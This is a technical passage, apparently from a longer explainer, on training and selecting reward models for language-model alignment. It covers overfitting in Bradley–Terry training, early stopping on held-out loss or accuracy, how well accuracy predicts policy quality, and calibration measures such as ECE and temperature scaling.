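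If each answer had its own separate score, every pair in such a dataset would behave like the one between A and C. Full training would put every preferred answer infinitely far above its rejected partner, and the model could not score a new answer. A reward model has to calculate its scores from features that many answers share. If the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them, training is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two answers in each pair.

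Sharing gives some protection against lucky wins. An answer in the form of a numbered list may appear only once, but the model can learn how much that format matters from thousands of other numbered lists. This protection depends on how often a feature appears in the training pairs, so the counterpart of C is an answer with a feature that few pairs contain. Sharing also makes a lucky win more harmful, because if an answer in an odd format wins by chance, the model may raise its score for every answer in that format.

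The margins can still grow without limit. In the logistic regression, this happens if some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, because multiplying those weights by ten makes every margin ten times wider and lowers the loss. Contradictory labels often rule out such weights when there are few features and many pairs. But a reward model with billions of trainable weights can also change the features, which makes it much easier to fit every label.

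Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with this loss can recover the true preference probabilities as the data grow, if the true scores vary smoothly with the features and training gets close enough to the best fit. But their theorem doesn't rule out what happens in the bandit. They cap the penalty for any one badly wrong probability, because the error measure could otherwise be infinite. They also treat the features as fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole language model, which changes the features.

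### Pairs that are close together or far apart

In a network, two pairs with the same margin can have very different effects on the weights. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, trace this to the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes for an answer just before the final layer turns it into a score. For that layer, the size of the gradient from one pair is

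σ(−d) × ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖

where h is the hidden state and the bars denote the length of the difference. The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the two answers as the network represents them. For the rest of the network the formula gives only an upper limit, up to a constant, and assumes that the network is smooth near its current weights.

The distance also predicts the full gradient well in practice. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two for a reward model built on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation rose from 0.68 at the start to 0.93 after some training. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with a greater distance had larger gradients.

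The distance between a pair's two responses has little to do with how much the model can learn from the pair. A refusal and a harmful answer look nothing alike, so the network places them far apart. Two programs can be almost identical even though one doesn't work. In one of the paper's examples, a single letter separates a correct program for finding a number's largest prime factor from an incorrect one. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs like this had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients of any category.

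The margin formula shows what this does to confidence. Suppose that only the final layer is trained and that pairs don't affect one another. The growth of a pair's margin is then proportional to the square of its distance D:

e^d + d = D²t + 1

A pair twice as far apart as another reaches any given confidence in a quarter of the time. When the closer pair reaches 90%, the other is at 97%, and a pair ten times as far apart as the closer one would be at 99.9%. A developer who keeps training until the model has learned subtle differences will therefore also make it extremely confident about obvious ones, so no single stopping point suits both.

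Small gradients can sometimes help. Xie and colleagues point out that two answers may also be close because they are near-duplicates, and the label on such a pair is often little better than a guess. Learning these pairs slowly delays memorising bad labels. Xie and colleagues argue that most close pairs in their two datasets were hard but meaningful, because the data were carefully curated and pairs with equal ratings had been removed. Their main results support this, since a version of the loss that corrects for distance improved accuracy mostly on reasoning. But they trained every model for only one epoch, so the experiments don't show how the imbalance develops over longer training.

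### Hidden states that spread apart

The distances change during training. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines which part of the network makes the margins grow. A margin can widen because the final layer's weights get larger, the two hidden states move apart, or the difference between those states lines up better with the weights.

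The reward models had 1 billion to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 51,200 pairs labelled by ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model. In four models, each trained with four random seeds, the overall size of the final layer's weights stayed within about 2% of its starting value of 1. But the distance between preferred and rejected answers rose steadily over the epoch in both models for which the paper plots it. The distances also became more spread out, with a growing tail of pairs whose answers were very far apart.

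Hong and colleagues explain that the final layer hardly changes because its gradient is the product in the formula above, and one of the two factors is always small. The hidden states are close together at the start of training, and the prediction errors have shrunk by the end. Most of the growth must therefore come from the rest of the network.

This growth partly offsets the slowdown in the margin formula. As a pair's prediction error shrinks, its hidden states move further apart, so its gradient falls more slowly than it would with fixed features. Hidden states can spread even without noisy labels, since the labels here came from a gold reward model, ArmoRM, and contained no disagreement. But the measurements cover only one epoch, and the paper doesn't identify when the spreading becomes harmful.

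Hong and colleagues go further and argue that reward models fail on unfamiliar data mainly because their hidden states have uneven lengths. They tested each model on answers from the same language models that wrote the training answers, and on answers from four other language models. The plain Bradley–Terry model with 3 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had an accuracy of 85.0% on new answers to familiar prompts. The paper reports its other results as rank correlations, which convert to about 85% of pairs in the right order for new prompts and 79% when the answers also came from new models. The drop therefore came from unfamiliar styles of answer rather than unfamiliar prompts.

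The lengths of the hidden states also varied more between these test sets than they did in a model trained with a penalty on extreme scores. But all the lengths shown for the Qwen model lie between about 174 and 186, and those for a Llama model between about 91 and 93. Making a hidden state 2% longer without changing its direction changes the score by only 2%, so differences this small seem unlikely to cause most of the errors. The growing distance between the two answers in a pair is a more plausible cause of overconfidence, because it widens the margin directly.

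The team also tried a loss that pushes scores further apart than usual. If extreme scores are harmful, this should lower accuracy, and accuracy did fall by between half a point and two points on every test set for all four models. This is the closest the paper comes to a causal test, but the altered loss also requires every preferred answer to score above zero and every rejected one below it. An answer of middling quality can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so that requirement might have caused some of the drop. The paper doesn't report whether the hidden states spread further under this loss.

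Hong and colleagues also measured effective rank, the number of independent directions the hidden states occupy. For a plain Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on a benchmark of unfamiliar pairs. For the model trained with the penalty, it was about 33 on both. They take the gap in the plain model as a sign of overfitting. However, they trained only the model with the penalty themselves, and the plain model was a published Skywork-Reward checkpoint. Malik and colleagues list Skywork-Reward among the models trained for more than one epoch, so the gap could come from longer training, other settings or the missing penalty.

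Results from Xie and colleagues also weaken the claim that extreme scores are the main problem. The same penalty did not improve their Gemma model's average RewardBench score, which was 72.2 with the penalty and 72.3 without it.

### Biased labels

The bandit's labels are noisy but unbiased, since A wins more often because it is better. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute to overfitting and over-optimisation. Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula leaves this bias out. It assumes that each annotator adds a personal error to the true value of each answer, and that the difference between the two errors varies randomly around zero. If most annotators prefer long answers, the errors no longer average out.

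Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to give the longer answer a bonus of about 0.4 points. More data from the same annotators will only make its estimate of that bonus more precise. The held-out labels have the same bias, so learning the bonus lowers held-out loss and can raise accuracy.

Early stopping does little to prevent a length bias. It limits how much the model learns from features with little evidence, such as a rare format that won once by chance. Length varies in almost every pair, so the model has plenty of evidence for rewarding longer responses and can learn to do so early in the first epoch.

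## Stopping on held-out loss or accuracy

The simplest way to decide when to stop is to test the reward model throughout training on preference pairs it has not trained on. But loss and accuracy are often best at different checkpoints, both measurements are noisy, and a reward model that scores better on them doesn't always lead to a better policy.

### Setting up the test

The held-out pairs should not be near-copies of the training pairs. A random split of the pairs from one of InstructGPT's rankings, for example, might put A over B and B over C in the training set and A over C in the held-out set. A reward model that had memorised the ranking would get the held-out pair right without having learned anything general. Splitting by prompt prevents this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt on the same side.

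Ouyang and colleagues went further and split the data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and held-out sets. One user may send many versions of the same request, and a split by prompt would spread them across both sets. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 from any one user.

Held-out accuracy also depends on who labelled the held-out set. In a separate experiment, the team divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers who had contributed training data and 69.6% for those who had not. A held-out set labelled by the same people as the training set will not show that drop of about three points.

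The developer then chooses how often to test. One epoch of InstructGPT's reward-model training took about 500 updates, so testing every 50 updates would have given ten readings, compared with one from testing only at the end of the epoch.

Developers can use the readings in two ways. With patience-based stopping, training ends once a set number of tests in a row have failed to beat the best result so far, and the developer keeps the checkpoint that produced that result. With a patience of three, for example, a run whose best reading comes at the sixth test ends at the ninth. Developers can also finish the planned run and then pick the best of its checkpoints.

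The learning-rate schedule complicates both methods. InstructGPT's learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its starting value, so halfway through the run it was still at 55% of its peak. A checkpoint saved at that point lacks the small final updates it would have had if the run had been scheduled to end there. If the best checkpoint comes early, retraining with a shorter schedule is worthwhile.

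### Why the loss turns first

Held-out loss often reaches its lowest point while accuracy is still rising. To see why, return to the simplified reward model in which every margin has the same size m, and let p be its accuracy. If the margins grow by a small amount dm and accuracy rises by dp, the change in held-out loss is

dL = (σ(m) − p) dm − m dp

The first term is the effect of wider margins. It is positive when the predicted probability σ(m) exceeds the accuracy p, so wider margins raise the loss once the model is overconfident. The second term is the benefit of ranking more pairs correctly. The loss starts to rise when the first term outweighs the second, which can happen while accuracy is still improving.

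For example, suppose the margins have reached 2, which means 88% confidence, and accuracy is 72%. Widening every margin by 0.1 adds about 0.016 to the loss. Accuracy would have to rise by 0.8 percentage points to cancel that. If it rises by only half a point, the loss gets worse even though the model ranks more pairs correctly.

In a real reward model the margins vary, and a few pairs it ranks wrongly by a wide margin can dominate the average loss. The order isn't guaranteed, either. On one of their datasets, Zhu and colleagues saw both accuracy and loss get worse, so the two measures would have led to similar stopping points.

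Stopping on held-out loss gives a reward model with more moderate margins than stopping on accuracy, but it may sacrifice some ranking accuracy, especially on pairs with subtle differences, which a reward model tends to learn late. Accuracy is therefore the more natural choice for best-of-n sampling. For policy training, a team that stops on accuracy would have to correct the scale of the scores afterwards.

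### Ending the run or choosing afterwards

A measure that is good for comparing finished checkpoints can be bad for deciding when to stop. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary classifiers in *Don't stop me now*. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image datasets. They let every run finish, then used each measure to select a checkpoint twice, once from the whole run and once with a patience of 20 epochs.

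They used separate test data to calculate how much performance each choice lost relative to the best checkpoint in the full run. The table covers the part of the study closest to reward modelling, where the networks trained on cross-entropy and the goal was accuracy. The Bradley–Terry loss is also a cross-entropy loss. Each figure shows a bad case, since 95% of runs lost no more than that percentage of the best accuracy.

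| Measure used on held-out data | Images, full run | Images, patience | Tabular, full run | Tabular, patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 18.3 | 18.3 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| C-Loss | 1.6 | 1.6 | 19.3 | 16.3 |
| Accuracy | 1.8 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 19.8 |

On images, choosing by cross-entropy could lose ten times as much accuracy as choosing by accuracy. Changing the patience didn't affect that figure, which suggests the loss reached its minimum early and never returned to it. C-Loss limits the penalty for any one example, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate the average. It did far better than cross-entropy on images, but it was the worst of the three criteria on tabular data when the whole run was available.

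Accuracy was the best measure for tabular data after a full run and the worst with patience. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. The smallest tabular dataset left about 135 examples for validation, so each additional correct answer raised accuracy by 0.7 points. A network could improve gradually for 20 epochs without getting another answer right, so its accuracy would stay the same. Apicella and colleagues did not test this explanation.

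Their figures should not be applied directly to reward models, because the study included no transformers or language tasks and trained every network from scratch. The tabular runs lasted up to 20,000 epochs, whereas a reward model starts from a trained language model and rarely trains for more than three. The classifiers also had a simpler goal, test accuracy, which for a reward model is only a step towards a good policy.

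The distinction between choosing a checkpoint and stopping training should carry over to reward models, though, and their runs are short enough to act on it easily. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, about one epoch on 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs took six hours on two GPUs, while a single policy-training run took 12 to 18 hours on the same hardware. Finishing a second epoch and then choosing a checkpoint would have taken less time than one policy run, so there was little reason to stop early on a noisy signal.

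### How much of a difference is noise

If a reward model has true accuracy p, its measured accuracy on n independent held-out pairs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 pairs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so measured accuracy could easily come out anywhere between 67% and 73%. Reducing the error to half a point takes about 8,400 pairs. Singhal and colleagues' reward model for web questions scored 61.5% on about 1,600 evaluation pairs, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Their Stack Exchange model scored 70% on 10,000 pairs, with a standard error below half a point.

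Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so counting them separately makes the margin of error on the accuracy look too small. Resampling whole prompts and recalculating the accuracy each time gives a safer estimate of that margin.

Held-out loss is noisy too, and the noise grows as the reward model becomes overconfident and its margins widen. If all margins have size m, a wrongly ranked pair has a loss exactly m higher than a correctly ranked one, so the standard error of the loss is m times that of accuracy. On 1,000 pairs at 70% accuracy, the standard error of the loss is about 0.014 when the margins are 1 and 0.058 when they are 4.

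Comparing two checkpoints on the same pairs removes much of the noise, because the hard questions and bad labels are the same for both. Only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 60 of 1,000 pairs, and the later one is right on 40 and the earlier one on 20. The later checkpoint is ahead by two percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. If the developer had tested each checkpoint on its own set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error would have been about 2.0, and a two-point lead would have been weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better.

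Choosing the highest of many readings also introduces a bias. If ten checkpoints are equally good and any two of them disagree on 60 of the 1,000 pairs, the highest reading will be about 0.8 points too high on average, because that checkpoint happened to score correctly on more of the disputed pairs. Testing each checkpoint on a different set of pairs would raise the average excess to about 2.2 points.

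The remedy is to keep a third set of pairs for a single test of the chosen checkpoint and report that result. Singhal and colleagues describe only one evaluation set for each dataset, so the accuracies they report probably come from the same pairs used to decide when to stop. With only one or two epochs to choose from, the bias is likely to be small. It would matter more for a team choosing among 20 checkpoints from each of several runs.

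Testing the selected checkpoint on fresh data corrects the reported accuracy but doesn't improve the selection. When several checkpoints score too closely to tell apart, the earliest is a sensible default because its reward margins have had less time to grow.

Some errors are too rare for held-out loss or accuracy to detect. In the three-armed bandit of Zhu and colleagues, a held-out set of 1,000 pairs would contain only about one comparison involving C, the answer that the reward model can rank first because of a lucky win.

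### Does accuracy predict the policy?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then optimised a policy against each reward model by best-of-n and by PPO with no KL penalty. Each reward model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, giving 90 combinations.

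For each combination, the paper measures the proxy's accuracy against the gold model's preferences and the quality of the resulting policy. Quality is the policy's gain in gold score divided by the gain from optimising the gold model directly, so 1 means optimising the proxy worked as well as optimising the gold model, and 0 means the policy did not improve. The paper calls this ratio regret, although a higher value means a better policy.

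| Measure of agreement | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Average of 1/rank for the policy from the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Spearman correlation compares rankings and would be 1 if more accurate proxies always gave better policies. In the second row, 1 would mean that the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy, and 0.5 that it always gave the second best. Picking one of the nine at random would average 0.31. Accuracy was a useful guide, but the most accurate proxy often did not give the best policy, and proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they are worth far fewer than 90 independent tests.

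There is a simple case in which accuracy would be all a developer needed. Wen and colleagues suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Selecting answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The paper finds the relationship between accuracy and the real share of a score gain numerically, but it also has an exact form:

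real share of a score gain = cos²(π × accuracy)

At 70% accuracy, about 35% of any gain in score is real, rising to 50% at 75% accuracy and 65% at 80%. Under these assumptions, two reward models with equal accuracy would be equally safe to optimise against.

The experiments did not fully match this. With one gold model, the true score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group. The noise in a real reward model depends on the answer. A bonus for length, for example, affects every long answer in the same direction, so optimisation can exploit it repeatedly.

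How well accuracy predicted downstream performance also depended on the choice of held-out pairs. The most informative pairs were a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer and a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model judges mostly good answers. Accuracy on a held-out set full of obvious contrasts would therefore not predict the results of a PPO run well.

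The subject of the prompts also mattered under best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with policy quality on mathematics, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. PPO showed no such pattern, and even accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with policy quality on mathematics.

Accuracy predicted policy improvement much less well in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which used 13 published reward models from different developers. The team trained four small language models against each reward model and measured the improvement with a separate gold model, ArmoRM. They also measured each reward model's accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts and on RewardBench 2. ArmoRM supplied the labels for both, so a difference between the two accuracies can't come from different labellers. The Spearman correlations below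 are calculated from the paper's published results.

| Language model being trained | Accuracy on policy-training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.18 |

For all four language models, RewardBench 2 was a worse guide than accuracy on the policy's own prompts, but neither was a good one. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.56 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only OLMo's −0.89 on RewardBench 2 is that large, and it means the reward models that did best on the benchmark tended to produce the smallest improvements.

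The same reward model can improve one policy and harm another. A 1.8-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 ranked 82.8% of the pairs from the policy-training prompts correctly, the sixth-best result of the 13 reward models. It improved OLMo more than any other reward model did, but it made the smaller Llama and the Qwen model much worse than before training, so no single accuracy figure could have predicted all three results.

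The two studies probably reached conflicting results because they compared different kinds of reward models. Wen and colleagues varied only the share of reversed labels, and reversing more labels lowers both accuracy and policy quality. The 13 published models also differed in size, training data and the spread of their scores, all of which can affect the policy without changing accuracy much.

Checkpoints from one run are closer to the first case, because they share their data and architecture. But the best few may differ by only a point or so in accuracy, and correlations across a wide range are weak evidence about differences that small. Accuracy can rule out a checkpoint that is clearly undertrained or damaged, but neither study shows that it can pick the best of several good ones.

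When held-out labels are biased, the reward model with the higher accuracy can produce the worse policy. On Stack Exchange, always choosing the longer answer gets 59.6% of pairs right. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that length no longer predicted the label, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but simulated judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of the standard policy 57% of the time, even though its answers were much shorter. On synthetic dialogues, the same balancing lowered accuracy from 80% to 73.1%, and the new policy won only 44% of comparisons. A drop in accuracy can therefore mean that the reward model has lost a bias or something useful, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

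### Testing closer to the final use

InstructGPT's supervised stage ran for 16 epochs, and human ratings kept improving after held-out loss began to worsen. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final models by their reward-model scores on validation prompts, which predicted human preferences better than held-out loss did.

The loss in that stage measures the probability the model assigns to one person's exact wording. Most prompts have many good answers, so a model can assign that wording a lower probability and still write something people like. The reward model scored the model's own answers, which was much closer to what the team cared about.

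The team still used held-out loss for the models that would go on to PPO. It trained them for only two epochs and chose learning rates that gave low loss on both the human-written answers and ordinary text. Unlike the others, these models were a starting point for more training.

A small best-of-n trial can serve a similar purpose for a reward model. The developer generates a set of answers to each of several hundred prompts once, and every shortlisted checkpoint scores the same answers. When two checkpoints choose different winners, an independent judge compares the two answers. The trial requires no policy training, and it tests the reward model on answers the policy actually writes.

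Two checkpoints that differ only in the scale of their scores would tie in the trial, even though they could produce different policies under PPO.

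## Stopping on calibration

Calibration does tell such checkpoints apart, because it compares a reward model's predicted probabilities with how often its predictions come true. It can reveal the overconfidence that long training tends to produce. But a developer can often fix this after training by dividing every score by the same number, so overconfidence isn't always a reason to stop.

### Expected calibration error

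The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a developer sorts the predictions on held-out pairs into bins by probability, such as 70% to 80%. In each bin, the developer compares the average prediction with the share of predictions that came true. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

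The earlier reward model ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly. If every margin has size 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one, so the ECE is 3 percentage points. If every margin has size 4, the predicted chance is 98% and the ECE is 28 points.

This calculation compares the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer in each pair wins with how often it does win. Datasets usually list the preferred answer first, so a developer who instead checked how often the first answer won would find an observed frequency of 100% in every bin. On the 100 pairs, this mistake gives an ECE of 41 points for margins of 1 and 31 points for margins of 4, so the badly overconfident model looks better. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, avoids the problem by counting every pair twice, once in each order. With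 margins of 4, the 98% predictions then come true 70% of the time and the 2% predictions 30% of the time, and the ECE is 28 points again.

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident model's points form a flatter line, below the diagonal for predictions above 50% and above it for predictions below 50%.

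### Noise, bins and uninformative models

When bins contain few pairs, chance alone produces gaps between predicted confidence and actual accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its predictions evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100%, its expected calibration error (ECE) would average about 3 percentage points on 1,000 held-out pairs and about 10 on 100. Wider bins reduce this noise, but they can hide real errors, because overconfidence at one end of a bin can cancel underconfidence at the other.

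In the 100-pair example, all the predictions fall in one bin, and the observed 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points. Chance could easily explain the 3-point gap, but not the 28-point gap.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a useless model can also have a low ECE, for example if it always predicts the dataset's average outcome. A reward model can come close to this at the start of training, when its margins are small and it gives nearly every pair even odds. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest ECE might therefore keep one that has learned almost nothing.

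The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, doesn't have this flaw. Lower is better, and on the 100 pairs the score is 0.250 for the model that gives even odds, 0.211 for the model with margins of 1 and 0.290 for the model with margins of 4. Held-out loss ranks the three models in the same order.

ECE works better as a limit than as a target. When choosing settings such as the learning rate, *RewardUQ* first rejected any with an ECE above 5 points on held-out pairs. It then ranked the rest by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A developer could similarly discard checkpoints above the limit and keep the most accurate of the rest. With 1,000 pairs in ten bins, though, noise alone could account for 3 of the 5 points.

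### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by a single number T, which the developer chooses to minimise held-out loss. For the model with margins of 4 and 70% accuracy, the best T is 4.7, as given earlier, which reduces the ECE to zero. Every pair keeps its order, so accuracy stays the same and best-of-n picks the same answers. The developer should measure the new ECE on pairs that were not used to choose T.

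A related method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, and predicts σ(a × margin + b). *WildReward* (2026) applied it to a reward model trained by ordinal regression, which learns ordered ratings instead of pairwise choices. The paper fitted a and b on half of the RM-Bench Normal benchmark and measured an ECE of 2.76 points on the other half. That is a good result for such a simple correction, but both halves came from the same source, which is the easiest case. For preference pairs, b should normally be zero, because otherwise the predicted probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A would not add up to 100%.

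If a reward model is equally overconfident everywhere, temperature scaling corrects the problem and there is no need to stop training early. Scaling can also reverse the choice between two checkpoints. In the comparison above, held-out loss was lower for the checkpoint with 70% accuracy and margins of 1 than for the later one with 75% accuracy and margins of 4. With the best temperature for each, the loss is 0.611 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.562 for the later one.

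A developer who intends to rescale the scores should therefore fit T to each checkpoint before comparing the checkpoints' losses. The developer also has to apply the rescaling in policy training, by dividing the rewards by T or, equivalently, multiplying β by T.

### Overconfidence that rescaling can't repair

One temperature can't correct a reward model that is more overconfident on some kinds of pairs than others. Suppose every margin has size 4, but the model is right on 85% of mathematics pairs and only 55% of creative-writing pairs, with 50 pairs of each. A single temperature fitted to all 100 pairs would give each a confidence of 70%, which is too low for mathematics and too high for creative writing.

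| Pairs | Accuracy | Predicted probability | After dividing by 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 85% | 98% | 70% |
| Creative writing | 55% | 98% | 70% |
| All | 70% | 98% | 70% |

After rescaling, the overall ECE is zero, yet the model is 15 points underconfident about mathematics and 15 points overconfident about creative writing. A developer would see this only by computing the ECE for each subject separately.

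A developer can fix even this problem without stopping early, by using a different temperature for each type of prompt. This doesn't change the rankings that best-of-n and policy training use, because both compare answers to the same prompt. Here the mathematics scores need a temperature of about 2.3 and the creative-writing scores about 20.

Temperature scaling fails when the overconfidence differs between answers to the same prompt. In the three-armed bandit, after 7,400 training steps, the reward model still gets A's chance of beating B right but gives C a 90% chance of beating A, when the true figure is 27%. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, so the best temperature is close to 1 and barely changes C's score. No positive temperature could put A back in first place, but stopping early would have kept it there.

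This kind of overconfidence justifies stopping early, but ECE detects it poorly. Comparisons with C are so rare that the 63-point error on them adds just 0.06 points to the overall ECE. A developer needs a test aimed at the answers most likely to cause problems.

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests reward models for arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues check whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

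For example, suppose the seven colours score between 2.5 and 3, and a wrong answer, "brown", scores 1.5. The reward model passes both checks. If "red" scored 6 instead, the model would still rank every correct answer above "brown", but the gap between "red" and the lowest-scoring correct answer would be larger than the gap between that answer and "brown".

The subset detects unevenness in the scores, which temperature scaling can't repair, so it is a useful addition to ECE for choosing a checkpoint. It can't detect uniform overconfidence, because multiplying all the scores by four would multiply both gaps by four. With only 102 prompts, a change of a few points could also be noise.

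A good average on the benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on Ties. Malik and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model that averaged 76.1 over all six parts and scored 88.3 on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B had nearly the same average, 75.5, but scored only 67.4 on Ties.

### Calibration measured on published reward models

Thies and colleagues measured the ECE of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out the Ties subset. They converted the scores of the four answers to each prompt into probabilities that add up to one, then pooled the probabilities for all the answers into ten bins of equal width. They found that calibration and accuracy were most strongly linked on the safety subset and on the subset that tests whether a reward model detects off-topic answers.

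When a reward model chooses among four answers, pooling the probabilities of all four makes overconfidence look smaller than it does on pairs. Suppose the model gives its top-ranked answer a 98% chance of being best, splits the other 2% equally among the remaining three, and is right 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 28 points when measured on the top-ranked answers alone, but 14 points when measured on all four.

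The paper's appendix also gives each answer's probability as its score divided by the sum of the four scores. For a Bradley–Terry model, this is correct only if the scores are exponentiated first, a step the appendix omits. Dividing raw scores, which can be negative, would not give the model's confidence.

In *RewardUQ*, reward models built on versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters had expected calibration errors below 10 points on RewardBench. The smaller models gave many pairs near-even odds and tended to be slightly overconfident when they were more certain. Gains on the paper's score for confident correct and confident wrong predictions shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to the larger models' greater overconfidence.

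*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also reports accuracy and calibration improving together on RewardBench. Its baseline, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, had 69.6% accuracy and an ECE of 26.7 points. The paper's ordinal reward model reached 81.0% and 10.6 points, and a version trained with a further fine-tuning method reached 90.9% and 5.2 points. The team grouped the scores into bad, normal and good before computing ECE, so these ECE figures aren't directly comparable with those computed on pairs.

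All these results compare different models or training methods. Better data or a better starting model can improve both accuracy and calibration, but further training on the same pairs may raise accuracy while making calibration worse. The correlation between accuracy and calibration across models therefore doesn't mean that the most accurate checkpoint in a run will be the best calibrated.

### When ranking and calibration come apart

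*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in calibration between reward models that were about equally good at best-of-n. These models read the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software problem and score the attempt by its predicted probability of success. They predict this probability for each attempt separately rather than using the Bradley–Terry formula.

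The team varied the mix of successful and failed attempts in the training data while keeping the total fixed. When failures rose from a third of the data to eight-ninths, the ECE on attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash rose from 8 to 35 points. But best-of-32 selection still solved 60.2% of the problems, down from 62.0%. Training on mostly failed attempts had probably made the reward model score everything too low. A Bradley–Terry model wouldn't have this problem, because a constant error in every score cancels out of the margins.

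Shum and colleagues also trained policies on two early reward models that raised best-of-n success by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The policy trained on the first improved steadily, while training on the second became unstable and collapsed. The first reward model's ECE was about a third of the second's.

This doesn't show that poor calibration caused the collapse, because the second reward model was also worse at ranking. Its chance of scoring a random successful attempt above a random failed one was 9.5 percentage points lower. Best-of-n didn't reveal this weakness because it depends only on which attempt scores highest. A cleaner experiment would be to recalibrate the second model's scores without changing their order and train another policy on them. If training still collapsed, poor calibration could not be the only cause.

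### Which labels and which answers

A reward model can be calibrated against one set of labels and miscalibrated against another. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B. If each held-out label comes from one labeller, a calibrated reward model should predict 73%. If each label is the majority vote of five labellers, A wins 87% of the time, and a prediction of 73% is underconfident. If each label comes from a single AI judge that always chooses A, the calibrated prediction is 100%.

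Majority votes make sense when most disagreement is error, as with questions that have a factual answer. Individual labels are better when people have different tastes, because the probabilities then show how divided they are. Even then, one score per answer can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equally good from a pair on which people are firmly and evenly split, since the prediction is 50% for both. Halpern and colleagues (2025), cited by Thies and colleagues, train several reward models so that their combined prediction matches how annotators divide.

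Calibration also depends on the source of the answers. Shum and colleagues tested three reward models on attempts by three coding agents. The table gives each ECE in percentage points.

| Reward model | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 16.4 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE | 11.8 | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| SWE-RM | 8.0 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The SWE-Gym model's ECE was 12 points higher on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max than on those by OpenHands-LM-32B, even though the model separated successes from failures slightly better on the Qwen attempts. SWE-RM was best calibrated on the two Qwen agents, probably because its training data included attempts by Qwen3-Coder models.

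A policy in training could cause a bigger shift than a change of agent, because it moves towards the answers that the reward model overrates. The reward model in the earlier example gives five points too many to an odd kind of answer. Such answers are too rare among held-out pairs to affect the ECE much, but policy training with a small β makes them the norm. If they are no better than ordinary answers, they should win half of their comparisons with them, but the reward model gives them a 99% chance of winning each one.

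A temperature fitted before policy training can't account for changes in the reward model's calibration on the new policy's answers. The developer would have to collect labels on those answers and measure the calibration again.

### Calibration as a rank

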